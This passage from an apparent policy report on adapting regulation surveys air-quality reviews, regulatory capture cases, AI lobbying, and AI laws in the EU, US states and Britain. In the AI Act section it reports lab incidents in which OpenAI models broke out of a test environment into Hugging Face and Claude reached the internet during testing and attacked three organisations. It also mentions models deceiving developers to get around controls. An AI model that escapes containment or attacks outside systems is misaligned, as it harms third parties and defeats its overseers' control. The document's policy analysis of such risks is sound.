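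The research changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The early standard covered total suspended particles because officials were worried about visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles did more harm. In 1987 the agency switched to particles up to 10 micrometres across, about a seventh of the width of a human hair, and in 1997 it added a limit for those up to 2.5 micrometres. In one of the main studies, Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 people in six cities and compared their death rates, allowing for smoking, occupation, weight and other factors. A follow-up in the 1990s let them see how death rates changed as the air changed. The EPA's review corrected a standard that no longer matched the risk, which APHIS could not do with its crop rule.

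The EPA has rarely reviewed its air standards on time. Nine deadlines passed between 1980 and the end of 2020, but it completed only five reviews of its particle standards, or roughly one every eight years. Several reviews of air standards began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be shorter than the science needs. Still, the deadline in the statute gave outsiders grounds to sue, whereas nobody could sue the FAA for failing to revisit its 250-gram threshold.

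The latest round shows how much politics, as well as new evidence, can still influence the process. In 2020 the science committee split over whether to keep the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Members who wanted a lower limit cited studies that found harm even after excluding people exposed to more than 12. The others thought the evidence too uncertain, and President Trump's EPA administrator sided with them. In 2021 President Biden's administrator replaced the committee's members and began reconsidering the limit. The EPA added newer studies to its summary, the new committee unanimously favoured a lower limit, and in 2024 the agency lowered it to 9.

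Industry groups and a coalition of states sued over the EPA's 2024 fine particulate standard. After Trump returned to office, the EPA changed sides and asked the court to strike down the rule, which would have spared the agency from writing a new one and taking public comment (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges called the five-year review "an action-forcing device" and held that the EPA may also revise a standard early without a full review, because otherwise it could not respond promptly to new findings. The Kentucky Attorney General has petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case.

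### Tools for revising a rule

Few agencies will get a research programme like the one for particles, but there are cheaper ways to keep a rule open to change.

| Tool | Example | What forces a fresh look | Where new evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | FinCEN's 2013 reading of money transmission | Nothing | Firms' questions | Cannot go further than the statute behind it |
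| Sunset clause | Undetectable Firearms Act | The expiry date | Nowhere, unless legislators order a study | Routine renewal, or lapse by accident |
| Exemptions that yield data | FAA waivers for drone flights | Each application | What applicants ask for and do | Takes up staff time |
| Conditional approval | Staged licensing of medicines in Europe | Each new stage | Patients who take the drug early | Hard to take back once patients rely on it |
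| Threshold the agency may alter | EU criteria for gene-edited plants | A review date, if the law sets one | Nowhere, unless the law pays for it | Can sit unchanged for years |
| Scheduled review with research | US air quality standards | A deadline that courts enforce | Dedicated studies | Slow, and reopens old disputes |

Guidance is the quickest way to keep rules current. In 2015 Britain's transport department published a code of practice for testing driverless cars, which interpreted existing traffic laws, some over 150 years old, in a way that allowed trials on public roads. The department could do this only because the old laws were general and did not specify, for example, what a driver's hands must be doing.

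Exemptions and conditional approval are the only cheap tools that routinely produce evidence. Under the European Medicines Agency's staged approach, a drug goes first to the patients who stand to gain most, and doctors record how they fare before the agency widens the licence. Under ordinary licensing, most systematic observation stops just as the number of patients jumps. Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND argued for a similar approach to driverless cars. She thought regulators should perhaps allow them when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, because they would improve faster with use. That depends on regulators seeing the accident data and being able to halt the programme if the cars do not improve as expected.

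A power to adapt rules has no effect unless officials use it. New York went five years without using its power to grant conditional cryptocurrency licences. The NIH did better once it had a procedure for amending its gene-splicing rules. An adjustable threshold therefore needs a date on which someone must decide whether to adjust it, preferably someone other than the officials who set it.

### A sunset clause at work

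Congress put a sunset clause in its law against plastic guns, the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988. In the 1980s the Austrian company Glock began selling a pistol with a polymer frame, and American newspapers called it a "hijacker's special" that could pass through airport metal detectors, although its barrel and slide were steel. The act bans any gun that is harder for a metal detector to find than 3.7 ounces (105 grams) of stainless steel, and requires the main parts to look like gun parts on an X-ray. When the act passed, it did not ban any mass-produced gun, including the Glock, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024).

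The law was to expire after ten years. Congress renewed it for five years in 1998 and for ten in 2003, according to a speaker in the 2013 House debate (Congressional Record). In May 2013 the forecast began to come true, though Glock was not involved. A Texas group, Defense Distributed, put online the plans for a pistol that people could make almost entirely from plastic on a 3D printer, with a nail for a firing pin. The design included a steel block to satisfy the act, but the gun worked without it. The act does not require the steel to be part of the working gun, so a removable block is enough.

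The sunset clause should therefore have helped bring the act up to date when it came up for renewal in 2013. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted to broaden the act. The NRA (2013), the main gun-owners' lobby, announced that it had been working for months to stop him and opposed applying the law to gun parts or "the development of new technologies". Congress passed *Public Law 113–57* (2013), whose only operative change was to replace the number 25 with 35.

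Congress nearly let the act lapse at its next expiry. The Senate passed a permanent version in 2023 as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it, according to *Reed, Grassley Lead Effort to Renew the Undetectable Firearms Act*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. Lawmakers briefly extended the act through stopgap spending bills until March 2024, when they renewed it to 2031. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers guns, counted this as the fourth renewal.

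Nobody knows how much the law has achieved. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors brought no federal case in which a violation of it was among the five leading charges, although courts convicted 146 people under the related penalty provision between 2000 and 2022. A former federal firearms expert told The Trace that enforcement was largely symbolic, since modern scanners can find non-metallic threats. John Donohue, a law professor at Stanford, thought that the law deterred manufacturers from designing guns to beat detectors. Both could be right. As a precaution, the law costs gun makers almost nothing, but in 36 years of renewals Congress never used the expiry date to find out whether it worked. The expiry clause met half of McCray and colleagues' first condition, because it made Congress vote, but it met none of the second.

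### The costs of adaptability

Firms find it harder to plan around a rule that may change. Suppose a factory buys a filter that should last 20 years, under a standard that the government reviews every five. The standard will be reviewed three times before the filter wears out. If each review has a one-in-four chance of setting a limit the filter cannot meet, the filter has a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of remaining good enough throughout. According to Oye, firms also suspect that reviews will only tighten rules, though the EPA has relaxed some air standards after review. One design gives some firms a reason to welcome tighter rules. Under the American acid rain programme, power companies could save unused permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and the saved permits rose in value when the government cut the number of permits.

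Each review also restarts the lobbying. McCray and colleagues found little support for reviews from either side, which puzzled them because they had expected groups that lost the first argument to welcome another chance. They guess that firms value stability above a better rule, and that public-interest groups fear firms will outspend them in every review. Agencies are reluctant too. Staff told the researchers that their budgets barely covered new rules, and an agency that reverses itself looks weak.

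The most serious drawback is that people may stop taking the rule seriously. While the EPA was asking a court to throw out the 2024 particle standard, it did not officially identify the areas that breach it, a step required before states must plan to clean up their air. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ordered it to do so by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). An agency that is free to revise a rule early can also weaken it as well as strengthen it. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026), a firm that follows energy regulation, pointed out that the June ruling makes it easier for the present EPA to reopen the standard it failed to have thrown out. The Obama administration finished the review of the fuel-economy targets more than a year early, in January 2017, and kept the targets, but the Trump administration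 reversed that decision in April 2018.

The Dutch flood programme limits these costs by deciding in advance what will justify a change. Officials review the safety standards every 12 years. Between reviews, they start preparing larger works, such as a stronger levee, when a monitored measurement reaches a value they set beforehand. Landowners and builders can follow the same measurements. This approach is easier because the Dutch mostly treat flooding as a technical matter, as speakers at the IRGC conference acknowledged. Where the two sides dispute the measurements themselves, as they did over particles in 2020, they would probably dispute a signal agreed in advance too.

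## How industry influence shaped early rules

Firms lobbied over almost every rule in the earlier cases and helped draft several. That alone is not regulatory capture, because officials had to learn from somebody how a new technology worked, and the people who knew were usually the ones building it. To distinguish that kind of help from control, we need a theory of why firms want rules and a standard of proof.

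### Why an industry might want rules

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, is the classic argument that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Firms lack the government's power to compel people, so industries try to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products and fix prices. Cash subsidies are less attractive than they look, because new firms enter the industry to claim a share. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. Voters tolerate such schemes because following each one is more trouble than it is worth.

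Stigler's main test of industry influence concerned trucks, then a new technology. They began to take freight from the railways in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited their weight. Stigler expected strict limits where railway journeys were short, since trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000.

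The first criticism of Stigler in a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, which his old university publishes, is that he "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version of Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can do good and still favour big firms, as when costly drug trials protect patients but burden small innovators most.

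### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often infer capture from the mere fact that an industry gained. They count regulation as captured only if it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore supply three things:

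- an account of the public interest that evidence could refute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the first federal railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to come to see things the railways' way. Historians have often cited the letter as proof that the railways captured the regulator, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted.

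Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter subtract a rule's costs and the damage done by capture from the rule's benefits. If the rule is still worth having, they consider capture weak and recommend reforming the rule. If not, they consider capture strong and recommend that the government scrap or replace the rule. For example, if a rule brings benefits of $10 billion and costs $6 billion, industry influence that wastes $1 billion is weak capture, and influence that wastes $5 billion is strong.

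Stigler was describing rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think it is now more common for firms to weaken or remove rules that cost them money, which they call "corrosive" capture. They also accept that capture can be "cultural", with regulators absorbing the industry's way of thinking without noticing. They admit that they may miss real cases because they require proof of intent.

The public interest is especially hard to identify for an early rule, because the harm was still a forecast when the agency wrote the rule. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could serve as a measure of the public interest, but this helps little when the statute is older than the technology.

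### Are early rules more exposed?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators are most vulnerable to industry influence where technology changes fast, firms know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. In its account, officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask for it, and the dominant firms supply it.

A new industry may not yet have dominant firms with a market position to defend. In 1927 the regulator of American radio refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the stations already on the air. Moss and a co-author found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision, because it kept costs down and reception good.

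But the railways were an old industry that obtained rules against a new one, so an agency that acts early may still face powerful firms in older industries. Dean Ball makes a similar prediction about AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. Ball joined the White House science office the month the paper appeared.

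### Monsanto asks for rules, then for fewer

Monsanto wanted regulation before it had an engineered crop to sell. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a *New York Times* investigation, reconstructed the company's lobbying from its records and interviews. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should have any role in regulating field tests, but Monsanto executives changed his mind by raising the prospect of congressional hearings. In late 1986, four executives asked Vice President George Bush to champion federal rules for engineered food, hoping the rules would reassure shoppers.

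Monsanto's visit to Bush cannot explain the federal framework, which the White House had already published that June, though earlier lobbying may have helped shape it. Monsanto clearly meant to influence the rules, but it is hard to find evidence that it moved them away from the public interest, because people worried about the new crops also wanted oversight.

Conko and Miller (2005), in *Agricultural Biotechnology*, say Monsanto and other large firms had another motive, because they knew the expense of regulation would keep out smaller competitors. This account is not independent of the *Times* investigation, since Henry Miller, who had handled biotechnology at the FDA, supplied one of its harshest quotations. The industry's trade body, BIO, disputed a similar charge from him over rules for crops that make their own pesticides. According to *BIO Responds To Miller* in The Scientist, every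 member company developing such crops, large or small, had approved BIO's position that the rules should be narrower.

CAST's *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology by Small Businesses* found that universities and small companies were "almost entirely excluded" from the market. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this exclusion shows who gained but does not prove that they planned it.

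The evidence of regulatory capture is stronger for 1992. By then new managers at Monsanto wanted to get products to market quickly. In May Vice President Dan Quayle announced that genetically engineered foods would face no more oversight than other foods, which left safety testing to the companies. FDA scientists had objected in writing. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, called the belief that gene transfer had no worrying side effects "the industry's pet idea". The director of the agency's veterinary centre saw good scientific reasons to require tests and a government review of each food.

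Here policy moved in the direction the industry wanted, after heavy lobbying and against the advice of the agency's own staff. The case that industry influence decided the outcome is weaker because the administration was already cutting rules across the economy, and later research found the foods on sale no riskier than conventional ones. This looks like weak, corrosive capture, in which the public lost independent evidence more than safety. The industry may have lost more than the public did, since the activist Jeremy Rifkin told Eichenwald and colleagues that mandatory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilise opposition.

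### Drone firms on the FAA's committees

The FAA filled its 2015 drone registration task force by invitation, according to the FAA's *Huerta Announces UAS Registration Task Force Members* (2015). Eleven of the 25 seats went to companies that made, sold or planned to fly drones, including two for Amazon, and three more went to trade groups for such companies. An executive from Google X, Google's research arm, co-chaired the meetings with an FAA official. Pilots, airports, police chiefs and state aviation officials had seats, but no member represented privacy groups or people on the ground.

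The drone registration task force's members came mostly from industry, but they did not control the result. The FAA had already decided to require registration, and the members agreed not to debate it. Slides that EPIC (2016), a privacy campaign group, obtained from the government show that the agency planned to weigh the task force's advice alongside public comments. The FAA adopted the 250-gram limit and the single registration number per owner, but charged $5 where the members wanted registration to be free. If the industry had controlled the rule, the limit would probably have been closer to the 2 kilograms that DJI's employees later proposed.

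The Drone Advisory Committee, which the FAA created in 2016 to advise on wider drone policy, is harder to judge. Its first chairman was the chief executive of Intel. Federal law requires such committees to balance their membership, open their meetings and publish their records. This committee did much of its preparatory work through a subcommittee and three task groups, and EPIC sued for their papers in 2018.

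In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled against EPIC because the openness law covers groups that advise an agency, and the committee's subgroups advised only the committee. The judges cited minutes in which the committee sent drafts back for changes as evidence that it did not simply approve the subgroups' work. EPIC reported that Judge Robert Wilkins, in dissent, described the committee as "stacked with industry representatives" and warned that agencies could easily abuse the loophole. According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, the lawsuit still brought out 652 pages of records, and the FAA's replacement committee gave up subcommittees.

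Nobody has tied a particular drone rule to the committee's private discussions. Carpenter and Moss would call the allegation unproven, but their test depends on records of what firms asked for, and many of those records remain closed in this case.

### Cryptocurrency's career moves and campaign money

State law barred Benjamin Lawsky, the official behind New York's BitLicense, from appearing before his old department for two years after he left to become a consultant. In 2017 he joined the board of Ripple, a crypto company whose subsidiary had obtained a BitLicense in 2016. The department's general counsel had already joined itBit, the first crypto firm to win a New York charter.

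Nobody has shown that Lawsky or his colleague shaped the BitLicense with a job in mind. The licence hurt small firms badly, which fits the suspicion that insiders wrote it for their future clients, but the evidence on intent suggests otherwise. Circle, which received the first BitLicense, had attacked the 2014 draft and said it might have to block customers in New York. Complicated rules make the officials who write them valuable to companies even when those officials are honest, so a ban on appearing before the agency leaves most of the incentive in place.

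The crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, spent that year supporting a Senate bill to put much of crypto trading under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC is smaller than the securities regulator, which crypto firms feared more. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified to Congress, and a former CFTC commissioner ran the firm's American policy work. The CFTC's chairman later said he and his staff had met FTX's team ten times in 14 months, mostly about the firm's application to change how it settled trades. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of using more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations.

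The industry's intent and action were very clear, but the bill never passed, so policy did not change. The bill would also have required exchanges to keep customers' money separate from their own, which FTX was failing to do. The better evidence that FTX wanted an advantage over rivals came from developers of trading software that no company runs. They said a leaked draft would impose duties on them that only an exchange could meet.

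Fairshake, a political fund backed by crypto companies, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate banking committee and a prominent critic of the industry. He lost, and in July 2025 Congress passed the stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Brown might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried his state by 11 points, but other legislators could see that opposing the industry might put their own seats at risk.

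### An agency that promoted what it regulated

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1956 its own committee of reactor experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that Fermi, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission withheld the report and let construction begin. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not hurt the public.

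The commission also withheld an updated forecast of harm until 1973. A study it published in 1957 had put the toll of the worst reactor accident at 3,400 deaths. The update, from the mid-1960s, allowed for larger reactors and raised the figure to about 45,000.

Industry's influence on liability rules is easy to document. Manufacturers and utilities would not build reactors without protection from lawsuits, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident. But Congress also gave the Atomic Energy Commission its double mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, and in the 1950s influential members pressed for reactors faster than the utilities wanted to build them. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar problem at the agency that supervised offshore oil drilling, which legislators had given incompatible aims. By their test, the commission's failures owe at least as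 much to its design as to the firms it regulated. Congress split up the commission in 1974, and a separate safety regulator opened the next January.

### Facts that only firms hold

Some reliance on industry is unavoidable. In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of complex industries may favour firms even when trying to serve the public, because they need information that only the firms have. The result may still be better for the public than a ban or no rule at all.

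An agency that relies on firms comes under their control when it cannot check what they tell it or refuse what they ask. The FAA failed to check its task force's calculation of the drone weight limit, although it kept the power to refuse. Drug regulators are in a stronger position because a company must run trials and submit the results before it can sell a drug. The Atomic Energy Commission overrode its own experts, who were able to check what firms told it.

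Moss and Carpenter collect evidence, mostly from case studies, on several safeguards against industry pressure. The case studies show that agencies with a safeguard resisted pressure better, but not that the safeguard was the reason.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Congress overcame strong lobbies after alarming reports, as on toxic waste in 1980; mine inspectors grew stricter after publicised disasters | Needs visible victims, which a forecast lacks |
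| Scientists on the agency's own staff | Food, drug and disease agencies kept more independence than the federal firearms bureau | Managers can overrule them, as in 1992 |
| Comments from state and local officials | A study of Transportation Department rules found that they may offset business comments | Officials must know the technology |
| Court review | Judges can strike down rules with weak reasoning | Starts only once a rule exists and somebody sues |
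| Separating promotion from regulation | Nuclear safety got its own agency in 1975 | After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found the old promotional outlook still present |

Other ideas, such as paying staff to argue against the agency's favoured view, are still mostly proposals. Dividing an industry among several regulators makes it harder for the industry to win them all over, but by McCarty's argument, it could also leave each regulator with too few experts.

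### Lobbying over AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors, is an early attempt to describe industry influence on AI policy, based on interviews with 17 policy experts. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. As means of influence, fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss), thirteen direct advocacy, ten the capture of academics, and nine the control of information. Interviews can show what informed people expect, but they cannot establish that industry influence changed a policy.

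More evidence has since emerged of AI companies trying to influence policy. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million of federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million. In 2025 each reported around $3 million, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported more than $25 million. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a Fairshake donor, joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

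OpenAI's position has changed much as Monsanto's did. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

It is less clear whether the spending has changed rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although large technology companies had wanted the ban. There is better evidence of influence in New York, where the legislature passed an AI safety bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology firms and investors lobbied the governor against it, and the version she agreed to in December cut that maximum to $1 million. This is regulatory capture only if the higher fines would have served the public better, which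 depends on how much harm AI models may do.

People also move between AI companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had earlier hired Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI that year under an ethics waiver that let him keep some investments in the industry. Hiring a researcher who can check companies' claims gives an agency expertise it would otherwise lack, whereas an adviser with shares in those companies has a financial interest in the outcome. A blanket ban on moves between laboratories and government would prevent both kinds of appointment and leave agencies relying on the laboratories to explain their own tests.

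## How agencies are acting on forecasts about AI

Most of the rules that AI companies lobby over are recent, and governments wrote them before AI had caused a disaster. The European Union passed a binding law and set up an office to enforce it. The American federal government built a testing centre and is trying to stop states from writing rules, but California and New York have written them anyway. Britain has a testing institute but no AI statute. All of these governments are acting on forecasts of harm, which are nearly always stated in words rather than numbers.

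| Government | Forecast | Capacity | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The most capable models could help people make weapons, aid cyberattacks or escape control | AI Office and a panel of independent scientists | AI Act, with duties for large models since August 2025 |
| United States, federal | Models could help attackers with hacking, biology and chemistry; state rules could slow American firms | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An order against state AI laws |
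| California | A model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | A state office that receives incident reports | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Much the same as California's | New office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Sudden advances could catch the government unprepared; AI may soon improve itself | AI Security Institute | None yet; a proposed international compact |

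### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators forecast in the preamble that the most capable models might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape human control. They did not say how likely these harms were or when they might happen.

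The European Union needed a regulatory trigger that officials could check, so its AI Act sets a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

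*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that California's governor requested, notes that the Commission can also consider evidence other than that threshold, such as test results or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. The scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that falls below the threshold but looks dangerous.

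These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it relied on a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

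Other parts of the Act are late. The rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Lawmakers agreed to postpone most of these rules until December 2027, and to postpone the rules on AI inside products covered by other safety laws until August 2028.

The Commission is now considering its first case under the new powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, which Euronews described as the rules' first test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently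 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

The legislators were right that models might escape control, but the law they wrote may not cover it. The Act exempts research and mostly regulates models that companies put on the market. In both incidents, the models did their damage during tests, before they reached the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

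### American testing and state laws

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department asked CAISI to test models for abilities that could threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers, but gave it no power to stop a release. In 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

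California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked researchers for advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any bill.

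SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about each new model before releasing it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

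SB 53 covers danger inside the lab better than the AI Act does, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. But its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model hacked a company without hurting anyone, that might not count.

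New York's RAISE Act, which the governor weakened after lobbying by technology firms, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Enforcement depends partly on a new office in the Department of Financial Services, a department that took a year and a half to license Coinbase. Reading reports is easier than approving applications, but the office will still need people who understand AI models.

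In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order was based on a forecast that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their race with foreign rivals. White House officials had made much the same argument about online commerce in 1997. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to override these laws.

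### Britain's institute and the Manchester Compact

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the government, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test models by agreement with the companies, sometimes before release. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. In December 2025 it reported that leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10 per cent in early 2024. The FAA had no comparable measurements for drones before it began registering them.

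On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In his office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

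This order has a drawback, because an international agreement takes years to negotiate and the forecast behind this one is about the near future. In the meantime, Britain could give its institute a legal right to test models without settling what the rules should be.

### How the compute threshold is ageing

The European threshold now covers far more models than its designers had in mind. When legislators chose 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, the Commission believed it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Officials could have to supervise hundreds of models, most of them well behind the best.

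The threshold also misses capable models, because developers keep learning to do more with less computation. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note on SB 1047, gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training it cost a reported $6.3 million and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30 per cent of the European threshold and 3 per cent of the Californian one. R1 still scored higher on one test of general ability than leading models from a few months earlier.

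Lindsey also imagines a model smaller than GPT-3, trained only on material about building weapons. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 0.3 per cent of California's threshold, not the "3 percent" Lindsey gives. Newsom raised the same worry in his veto message, writing that small specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". Nathan Calvin, who had advised on the bill, answered that such models are beyond the reach of any regulation. If he is right, the case for a compute threshold depends on large models posing dangers that small ones do not.

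SB 1047 also had a cost threshold, which would have gone out of date even faster. The bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If it fell by the same percentage each year, about 28 per cent, the cost would be as follows.

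| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $112 million | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

By 2029, a developer could have trained a model with three times the compute in the bill's threshold without being covered by the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but lowering the cost threshold would have required a new law. An early draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause in 2024 after technology firms objected.

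SB 53 has no cost trigger, but its revenue test lets a start-up with little revenue avoid the heavier duties even if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

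Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute is useful as a first filter but should not be the only test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and data centre operators may be able to check it. Test results measure danger more directly, but they arrive only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture about 14 to 16 models a year, which an agency could plausibly supervise. It would still miss a cheap model like R1.

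### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, whereas the FAA's 2016 forecast of drone sales was far too high. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

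| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

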